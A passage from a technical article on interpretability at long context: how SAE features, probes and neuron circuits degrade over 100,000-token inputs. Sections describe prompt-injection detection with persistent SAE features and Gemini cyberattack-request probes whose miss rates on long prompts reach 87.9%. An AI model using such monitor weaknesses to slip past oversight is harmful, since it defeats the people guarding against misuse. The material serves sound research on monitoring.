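Under this assumption, the features on one token are independent of those on the next, and the number of active features has the same distribution at token 10 as at token 90,000.

Suppose the activation on *Supplier* varies independently with 60 facts from earlier pages, and the SAE can use only 50 features at once. Any 50 features can follow at most 50 of those variations. To keep the error low, the SAE has to switch to another set of features as the facts change, so two nearly identical activations can get different features. Lubana and colleagues prove that an SAE with low error must switch in this way wherever the activations have at least as many local dimensions as the SAE has active features. A researcher comparing two versions of the contract might therefore see features appear and vanish even though the activations barely changed.

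The proof doesn't show that real activations exceed a real dictionary's budget. The budget is also less fixed than the formula implies, since the SAEs in *Llama Scope* went from 50 active features to 55 on long documents.

### Rotary encodings and context extension

In the rotary position embeddings that most current models use, each head divides its queries and keys into pairs of numbers, and each pair turns at its own speed as the position increases. Pair d, counting from zero, in a head with D numbers completes a turn every

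2π × b^(2d/D) tokens

With b = 10,000 and D = 256, the fastest pair completes a full turn in about six tokens and the slowest in about 58,000. Training on texts of 8,192 tokens therefore covers only the first seventh of the slowest pair's turn, and longer texts produce angles that never occurred in training.

YaRN, a common method for extending a model's context, slows the rotation of some pairs. *MrRoPE* (2026) explains that YaRN leaves the fast pairs unchanged, slows the pairs that never completed a turn during training, and slows those in between by a smaller amount. To extend a model from 8,192 tokens to 131,072, YaRN makes the slowest pairs turn a sixteenth as fast.

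In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the unfamiliar angles matter. A model with 345 million parameters, trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, retrieved a planted fact every time at that length but never at 16,000 tokens. With YaRN and no further training, accuracy was 99% at 16,000 tokens and 44% at 128,000.

The rotation isn't applied directly to the residual stream, so it can affect a dictionary's input only by changing what the heads attend to. According to *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025), the usual methods for extending context preserve the average attention of heads that work by position, but shift the attention of heads that match meaning, especially over large distances. A model would need the latter heads to find the notice clause.

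Stretching can also affect short distances. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) cites work showing that a simpler method, which slows the rotation of all pairs equally, can impair retrieval at fixed distances and precise local alignment. A dictionary should therefore be trained on activations from the extended model, even if the training texts are short. A dictionary trained before the extension may fit the new activations less well, even on the first page of a prompt.

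### Attention spread over more tokens

Longer texts change attention even when the position encoding works well. Hu and colleagues gave some models an encoding that keeps only the fast-turning pairs, which avoids most of the unfamiliar angles. They then measured the entropy of attention, which is higher when a head spreads its weight over more tokens. For the same query tokens, the average change between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens of context was 2.6 nats with full attention. If a head spread its weight evenly at both lengths, the eightfold increase in tokens would add only 2.1 nats. In a model whose heads select a limited number of blocks, the average change was 0.2 nats.

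A head that averages over more tokens also tends to produce less varied outputs, much as the average of many dice rolls varies less than a single roll. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (Li, Boduljak and Zhou, 2025) measured one component of the first layer's attention output in Llama 3.2 1B. For random tokens without position encoding, its standard deviation fell in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of tokens. At that rate, it would be ten times smaller at 100,000 tokens than at 1,000. It also fell for natural sentences with the normal position encoding.

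For an SAE on attention outputs, this could mean that some features no longer reach their thresholds at late positions. This effect would oppose the first cause, since later activations may draw on more information while each head's output varies less. Evidence from one component in one layer is not enough to tell which effect is larger.

### Positional shifts in the activations

The most direct evidence that position itself changes activations comes from Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*. They averaged the activations at each position over about 32,000 texts. Averaging removes most of what is particular to any one text and leaves a positional vector pₜ. An activation is then

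xₜ = pₜ + cₜ

where cₜ depends on the text. In versions of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, only the first few tokens had distinct positional vectors after the first layer. By the seventh layer, the vectors differed across all positions.

They then ran models trained on 2,048 tokens on texts of 8,192. Past token 2,048, the positional vectors quickly became unlike any within the training length in the models whose predictions deteriorated, but remained similar to earlier ones in the two models whose predictions stayed stable. Methods for extending the context instead stretched the range of vectors from the training length over more positions.

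Dong and colleagues tested no SAEs, but the consequence for one follows from its encoder. If wᵢ is the encoder row of feature i, moving a passage from position 500 to position 90,000 changes that feature's score by

wᵢ · (p₉₀₀₀₀ − p₅₀₀)

even if cₜ stays the same. With a threshold of 1.0, a shift of 0.3 would turn on a feature that had scored 0.8, on every text.

Such a shift would be easy to correct. A researcher could estimate the positional vectors from many long texts, subtract from each late activation the vector for its position, and add the average vector from the dictionary's training range. Using excerpts that start at random places would keep the estimate from including what long documents have in common, such as their endings. If the correction removes most of the additional error, position was the main cause. No one seems to have tried this on an SAE.

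The size of the shift probably depends on the model. Hu and colleagues trained probes to read a token's position from its activation. In a model without any position encoding, the probes' error was 47% lower than that of a constant guess, compared with 15% lower in the same design with only the fast-turning pairs. In the middle layers of the model without an encoding, probes trained on the first 8,000 positions worked up to about position 16,000 and then got worse, so the activations beyond that point no longer followed the same pattern.

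### Length or content?

Documents of 100,000 tokens are mostly books, code repositories, transcripts and legal files, so the effects of length are easily confused with those of content, as in the *Llama Scope* test. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, feature directions faded far sooner in shuffled texts, although the positions were the same, which shows how much content can matter at a fixed length.

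Content can also change what a direction means. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They fitted it on general questions, including versions where the prompt told the model to give opposite answers, so that the direction would track more than the expected reply. Then they replayed a conversation in which a model came to describe itself as conscious.

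For questions on that topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, the factual answers now scored as less factual than the false ones. Answers to basic science questions mostly kept their original order. Conversations of only a few turns could cause this reversal, while a science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. Length was therefore not the main factor, although a long conversation offers more opportunities for a reversal.

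Lampinen and colleagues write that this challenges SAEs, which rely on each feature keeping its meaning. They fitted their direction with labelled questions and did not test SAE features. Still, researchers who measure reconstruction error at late positions should also check whether the features' labels still fit the text there, because reconstruction error would not reveal a change in meaning.

### Do longer inputs make activations sparser?

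In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that hidden states became sparser as inputs grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. This seems at first to contradict the idea that activations contain more as a text grows. They attribute the change to difficulty, since harder maths problems and additional wrong answer choices had the same effect.

Their main measure is the share of a vector's squared length that lies in its largest coordinates, for example the largest 10%. A vector can look sparser by this measure while containing more active features. A single feature whose direction is spread evenly over all 2,560 coordinates of the reference model would score only 10%, while fifty features that each lie along one coordinate would score 100%.

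| | Lubana and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Many positions in the text | Last token of the prompt |
| Layer | Dictionaries trained near the middle | Last layer |
| Measure | Independent variation across texts | Concentration within one vector |
| Length | Contexts of around 500 tokens | 8,000 to 64,000 tokens |

Jin and colleagues also report that the middle layers barely changed with length. The last layer has to predict one token, and Lubana and colleagues suggest that deep layers discard context no longer needed for this, so the two results are compatible. Jin and colleagues' result is a reason to check last-layer dictionaries separately, but it gives little information about the middle layers, where researchers more often use SAEs.

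### Retraining on long documents

The simplest remedy is to continue training the dictionary on long documents, as He and colleagues suggest for *Llama Scope*. This could teach it the shifted activations and the new kinds of content. For the reference model, collecting activations from 1,000 documents of 100,000 tokens each would take about 73 minutes on an H100 at half its peak speed. Training one SAE with 65,536 features on those activations would take about seven more minutes.

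A researcher can test whether length was the problem by training a second copy of the dictionary on the same documents cut into 1,024-token pieces, with the language model processing each piece separately. If both copies do equally well at late positions, the original dictionary only lacked the right kind of training text. Either way, retraining can change what features respond to, so their labels need checking again.

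If the SAE allows too few active features per token, retraining it with the same limit will help only partly. Raising the limit at late positions is easy to try. If the number of active features in *Llama Scope* kept rising by the same amount with every doubling of length, it would reach about 61 at 100,000 tokens. BatchTopK SAEs already allow some variation, because they keep the strongest features across a whole batch instead of a fixed number per token. But if every text in the batch is short, the SAE still learns its threshold from short texts.

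Allowing more features per token always reduces the error somewhat, so an improvement alone doesn't prove that the budget was the cause. A better test is to raise the budget by the same amount at early and late positions. If the gap between their errors closes, late tokens needed a larger budget. If both errors fall equally, the dictionary probably lacks features that late tokens need.

### Separating what the context predicts

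Temporal Feature Analysis, which Lubana and colleagues propose, abandons the assumption that tokens are independent. It splits each activation into two parts:

xₜ ≈ D(z_pred,ₜ + z_new,ₜ)

D is the dictionary. An attention module computes z_pred from earlier tokens, with no limit on how many features it uses. An ordinary sparse encoder then computes z_new from what remains.

In stories, the predictable features stayed similar within an event and changed at its boundaries. Their similarity to the slowly changing part of the model's activations was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary SAEs. In conversations, the predictable features separated the user's words from the assistant's, but the test covered only the first 350 tokens.

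It is less clear how much of the predictable part is information from earlier in the text. The predictable part made up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the new part explained about 65%. This could happen if much of the predictable part reproduces what all tokens have in common.

The method's computation grows with the square of the prompt length. This would be manageable at 100,000 tokens, where a module for 16,384 features takes about one second and 6.6 GB per layer. The number of nonzero features is a bigger problem. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports that its own trained version had about 3,700 per token on Gemma 2 2B, or 370 million per layer on a prompt of that length.

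Their version also explained only 62% of the variance, compared with 73% for an ordinary SAE, whereas Lubana and colleagues found the two methods about equal. It was trained on half as many tokens, in sequences of 256, which may explain some of the difference. Lubana and colleagues also report poor results in a deep layer and unstable training on Llama, which they fixed by changing the sparse encoder. An attention module trained on short sequences may itself fail on long ones, for the same reasons as the language model's own heads.

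### Features with a memory

Persistent SAEs use a much simpler form of memory. Each feature j has a state h that combines its previous state with its new activation a:

hⱼ,ₜ = λⱼhⱼ,ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λⱼ)aⱼ,ₜ

The decoder reconstructs the activation from these states. Training sets λⱼ separately for each feature, so a feature for a topic can fade slowly while one for a particular word vanishes at once. Reconstruction was about as good as with ordinary SAEs. The slowest 1% of features scored 0.80 at tracking the subject of a text, where chance is 0.5, compared with 0.52 for a random 1% of ordinary features.

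The memory is short, however. A state loses half its strength after ln(0.5)/ln(λ) tokens, which is 693 tokens at the highest λ the design allows, 0.999. A slow cosmology feature in Gemma 2 2B has λ = 0.918 and loses half its strength in eight tokens. Training sequences of 256 tokens do little to encourage slower decay. Even at the maximum λ, less than 0.01% of a state would remain after 10,000 tokens.

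The paper's longest practical test is on prompt injection, in which a document that an AI agent reads contains hidden instructions. A probe trained at the end of the suspicious passage still detected the injection from slow features up to 350 tokens later, while its accuracy on ordinary features fell towards chance. A feature with λ = 0.918 would retain almost nothing over that distance. Unless the useful features had much higher λ values, most of the signal must have come from the same features becoming active again, which the researchers also consider likely. In that case, the information was present in the language model's own activations.

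These SAEs don't correct for positional shifts either, because they still encode each token's vector in the usual way. They also need more storage, because each token has roughly 480 to 560 nonzero states instead of about 20 active features, although most of these states are weak remnants that contribute little to the reconstruction.

### Circuits built from neurons

Another approach uses no dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject after a prompt such as *The athlete that the managers like*. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, which made these circuits about as small as those built from SAE features.

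Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are mixed together. Circuits built from the neurons themselves were about a hundred times smaller. Arora and colleagues also used a better gradient method, which freezes the nonlinear steps and scores every neuron in a single backward pass.

Neurons are part of the model, so they have no reconstruction error at any position. But each neuron at each position is a separate node, and the reference model, with 10,240 neurons per layer, has about 35 billion such nodes on a long prompt. One backward pass can still score them all, but the researcher then has to choose which to keep. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system that groups and describes neurons automatically, keeps those that contribute at least 0.5% of the output score. If 60,000 neurons each contributed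 0.001% to the answer on whether the contract favours the supplier, all of them would fall below that limit.

Like attribution graphs, these circuits hold attention fixed, so they can't explain how a head came to attend to the notice clause. Someone also still has to work out what the neurons do. *ADAG* traced what activated neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 128-token texts. The eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers depended increasingly on text further back, so a description based on short excerpts may be wrong at token 90,000. Comparing the same neuron's dependence on earlier tokens in short and long versions of a document would show whether its role had changed.

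## Detecting a feature somewhere in a long input

Users often ask whether a feature fired (became active) anywhere in a text. Every additional token is another chance for it to fire by mistake, so a feature for notice periods could mislead a researcher on a long prompt even if it keeps its meaning at every position.

### How false firings add up

Let p be the chance that the feature fires on a token that has nothing to do with notice periods. The feature stays inactive on that token with probability 1 − p. If tokens are independent, it stays inactive on all T of them with probability (1 − p)^T, so

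chance of at least one false firing = 1 − (1 − p)^T ≈ 1 − e^(−pT)

If a feature has a 1 in 100,000 chance of firing falsely on each token, independently of other tokens, the chance of at least one false firing is 0.1% in a 100-token prompt and 63% in a 100,000-token prompt. If all 65,536 features in a dictionary had this false-firing rate, about 41,000 of them would fire falsely at least once in the longer prompt.

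Most detections would then be false. Suppose one text in a hundred contains a notice clause and the feature fires on 90% of such clauses. About 90% of the 100-token excerpts in which the feature fires would contain a clause, but fewer than 2% of the 100,000-token contracts in which it fires would.

Real tokens are not independent. *ContextBench* (2025) notes that some SAE features are active across a whole paragraph, such as one for French text. If false firings come in runs, the same per-token probability p produces fewer separate runs, so more prompts have no false firings. The extremal index θ measures this clustering, and *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications* (2020) interprets it as one divided by the average run size. The chance of at least one false firing in T tokens becomes about 1 − e^(−θpT).

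| Tokens | Independent firings | Runs of ten | p needed for a 1% chance, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 1 in 1 million |
| 100,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 63% | 1 in 100 million |

With runs of ten, the same problem therefore appears at ten times the length. The formula also assumes that the statistics are the same throughout the text, which is doubtful because activations change with position. If a positional shift doubled p, the 63% would become 86%.

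Raising the feature's threshold lowers p but makes the feature miss more true cases. If scores on irrelevant tokens follow a bell curve, reducing p from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million means raising the threshold from 4.3 to 5.2 standard deviations above their mean. A feature whose scores on relevant tokens average 5.5 standard deviations above that same mean, with the same spread, would then detect 62% of those tokens instead of 89%.

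Keeping the lower threshold and checking each firing is often better. At a false-firing rate of p = 1 in 100,000 tokens, a prompt of 100,000 tokens has one false firing on average, and a person or a language model can quickly read the 200 tokens around it.

### Ways of combining token scores

Taking the maximum is only one way to turn token scores into a score for the whole prompt. A researcher can also average them, or take the highest average over a moving window of, say, ten tokens. An attention-weighted score gives high-scoring tokens more weight:

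Σₜ e^(sₜ) sₜ ÷ Σₜ e^(sₜ)

where sₜ is the score of token t. (In practice, the weights usually come from a second learned direction.)

Suppose the ten tokens of the notice clause score 4 on average, all other tokens score 0 on average, and every score varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the approximate expected score of a prompt with and without the clause.

| Rule | T = 100, with / without | T = 100,000, with / without |
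|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4 / 0 | 0.0004 / 0 |
| Attention-weighted | 4.2 / 1.0 | 1.02 / 1.0 |
| Maximum | 5.5 / 2.5 | 5.5 / 4.4 |
| Maximum over a ten-token window | 4.0 / 0.6 | 4.0 / 1.4 |

The mean fails to detect the clause in the long prompt because random variation in the average is about eight times the clause's contribution. Attention weighting works well at 100 tokens, where the clause gets about 86% of the weight. At 100,000 tokens, the clause gets only 0.5% because the small weights on the many other tokens add up to nearly all of the total.

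With the maximum, the clause's score stays the same as the input gets longer, but the highest score from irrelevant text rises towards it. The moving window works best here because averaging ten tokens cancels much of the random variation. It would help far less if false firings came in runs of ten, and a window of 1,000 tokens would dilute the clause's score to 0.04.

A threshold set at one text length can be wrong at another, and the direction of the error depends on how the detector combines token scores. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) studies detectors of AI-written text, including one that averages over tokens. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of human writing, that detector flagged 29.4% of ten-token human passages, because averages over fewer tokens vary more. If a detector uses the maximum token score instead, false alarms become more common as texts get longer.

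### Gemini probes on prompts of 900,000 tokens

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most detailed test of these rules on long inputs. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using examples labelled harmful or harmless.

The long prompts were mostly computer code. Kramár and colleagues took short coding requests, had Gemini suggest related public code repositories, and added these repositories until the prompts were close to the model's limit. Harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. In the attack prompts, the harmful request came at the beginning, at the end, or just before the last repository. The published error rates combine these three placements, so they don't show whether the request's position mattered.

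All but one of the probes were trained only on short prompts and conversations, 3,175 in total, and the thresholds were also set using short prompts. As described earlier, the simplest probe, which averages over tokens, missed nearly all the long attacks. The table compares the more elaborate designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
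|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-weighted | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Maximum in training and use | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Attention-weighted within ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Attention-weighted, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
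| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The first two rows show the trade-off clearly. Attention weighting diluted the attacks until the probe missed most of them, and replacing it with the maximum caught every attack but flagged 44% of harmless prompts. (The paper's text blames attention weighting for too many alarms on long prompts, but its own results show the opposite.)

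The new designs avoid both extremes. One computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and takes the highest average. Another came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. AlphaEvolve started from an attention-weighted probe and arrived at a design that uses maxima and minima over the text. Differences of a few points between these designs mean little, since the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 231 long attacks.

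False alarms rose much less than they would have if firings were independent. For the probe that used the maximum throughout, the rate rose from 0.3% on short prompts to 7.8% on long ones. The paper doesn't give the average length of the short harmless prompts, but if it was 1,000 tokens, independent firings would produce a 93% rate at 900,000 tokens. False firings probably cluster strongly in particular passages or prompts.

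Training on long prompts also reduced the attention-weighted probe's miss rate from 87.9% to 1.3%, but it took 22 times the resources because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. A better way of combining scores worked nearly as well without any long training data. However, this method still needed varied training data. The windowed probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, and its training data had only 41 such attacks.

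### From probes to SAE features

A probe and an SAE feature both score a token by comparing its activation with a learned direction. A probe is trained to separate labelled examples, while an SAE feature's threshold is a compromise between reconstruction and sparsity, with no target for false alarms.

The arithmetic for combining scores is the same for probes and features, but the error rates don't carry over. Most of the Gemini probes also transform the activations with a small neural network and then use several directions at once, which a single feature can't do.

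There is little reason to expect SAE features to handle unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary probes do. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), classifiers built on SAE features often did worse than ordinary probes when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature for mentions of a living room scored 0.99 at separating English sentences with the phrase from those without it, where 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French.

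The same study shows why a fair comparison must let both methods combine scores across the text equally well. SAE classifiers that used each feature's maximum over the text beat last-token probes in 19.6% of datasets. When the ordinary probes could also use attention weighting, the SAE classifiers won in only 8.7%.

### Precision and recall by position

Evaluating a dictionary requires measuring detection precision and recall separately for each range of positions, in addition to reconstruction error. Precision is the share of a feature's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of relevant passages on which the feature fires.

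No published study seems to have measured both for SAE features at different depths of a long prompt. In the closest work on recall, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model passages that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the feature. Of 1,347 features of a *Gemma Scope* SAE that scored well on interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages and 23 on at most a fifth. Human raters judged 79% of the missed passages indistinguishable from real examples, so most misses were failures of the feature rather than of the generated text.

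Tian and colleagues used sequences of only 128 tokens. They also left out features that often stopped firing when they cut an example down to the ten tokens on either side of where the feature fired. Leaving these features out makes the test fairer, but it excludes features that depend on earlier text, which may be the most likely to change in a long prompt.

In *S³-Attention*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) used SAE features on long texts. They trained SAEs on attention keys and recorded the positions where each feature was active. To answer a question, they retrieved the passages that shared features with it. On one set of questions, the retrieved text contained the answer in 78% of cases, compared with 77% for BM25 keyword search and 84% for the two combined.

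These figures describe many features used together and aren't broken down by depth. Ma and colleagues also process the text in chunks and delete each chunk's keys and values after recording its features. The model therefore can't use earlier chunks when it processes a later one, and the later chunk's activations may resemble those of a short text.

Researchers could test this directly by inserting the same passages at tokens 1,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 90,000 of unrelated documents. Tian and colleagues' method could supply the passages. With 200 passages and a recall near 90%, the standard error at each depth would be about 2 percentage points.

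Measuring precision takes far more text because false firings are rare. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested each feature as a monitor on 200 irrelevant prompts. Even a feature that fired on none of them could have a false-alarm rate as high as 1.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that p, the false-firing rate per token, is below 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million irrelevant tokens without a false firing, or ten times as many if firings come in runs of ten. The reference model can process 30 million tokens, or 300 long prompts, in about 22 minutes on an H100. Covering ten ranges of positions separately would take under four hours. It is harder to make sure that none of the texts contains the concept.

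*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes features that seem to stand for whatever a particular passage is about, so they have no fixed concept to test. When a language model explained one of them using examples from a single text, it gave a specific topic, such as violence and death, but its explanation became vague when the examples came from different texts. A researcher who labelled such a feature from one document would find that the label had poor precision in the next, wherever in the input it was tested.

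### Whether the feature still affects the output

A feature can detect its concept perfectly at token 90,000 without affecting the answer. To test whether it has an effect, a researcher can delete the feature on the tokens of the notice clause and measure how much the score of *sixty* falls relative to *ninety*. Repeating the test with the clause at different depths, while keeping the question the same distance after it, would show whether the effect changes with depth. As in patching, the test needs a control, such as deleting an unrelated feature of similar strength.

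Testing a feature's effect in a long input requires a baseline on a short prompt, because some features have little effect anywhere. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that features responding strongly to a concept are often ineffective at making the model write about it. The effect of removing a feature also depends on the dictionary. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted features that fire on only one vocabulary item. This lowered the model's score for that item in 178 of 208 combinations of layer and dictionary. But with *Llama Scope*, the item stayed within twice its original rank at least 96% of the time, which suggests that other features carried the same information.

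Other kinds of directions can change their effect over a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing Gemma 3 27B's activations along one direction made it more likely to answer *yes* to a set of questions about chakras. After a conversation in which the model had claimed spiritual powers, the same push made it more likely to answer *no*. The effect did not reverse in a conversation about consciousness, so a direction that works in one long context may not work in another.

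*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured how well several methods could keep Qwen3 8B on a chosen concept for 20 turns. With the best method, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80%. With a common older method, it fell from 36% to 10% as the model began to repeat itself. The share also fell from 91% to 71% when the model was instructed to use the concept, so some of the decline may come from the long conversation itself.

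A feature's effect can change between prompts without anything being wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) distinguishes features tied to particular information from those that support an operation, such as copying. Deleting a copying feature should lower the score of *sixty* in a contract where that is the correct answer, and the score of *ninety* in a contract where the correct answer is *ninety*. For such features, the researcher should measure the effect on the correct answer for each prompt.

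The model may also fail to use the clause for reasons unrelated to the feature. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) placed the same facts at different depths of long prompts. Claude 4.5 Haiku's accuracy on questions that required inference dropped to nearly 50% for facts in the middle. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted stated facts almost perfectly at every depth. Researchers should therefore record whether the model answers correctly before they delete anything, and report the feature's effect separately for right and wrong answers.
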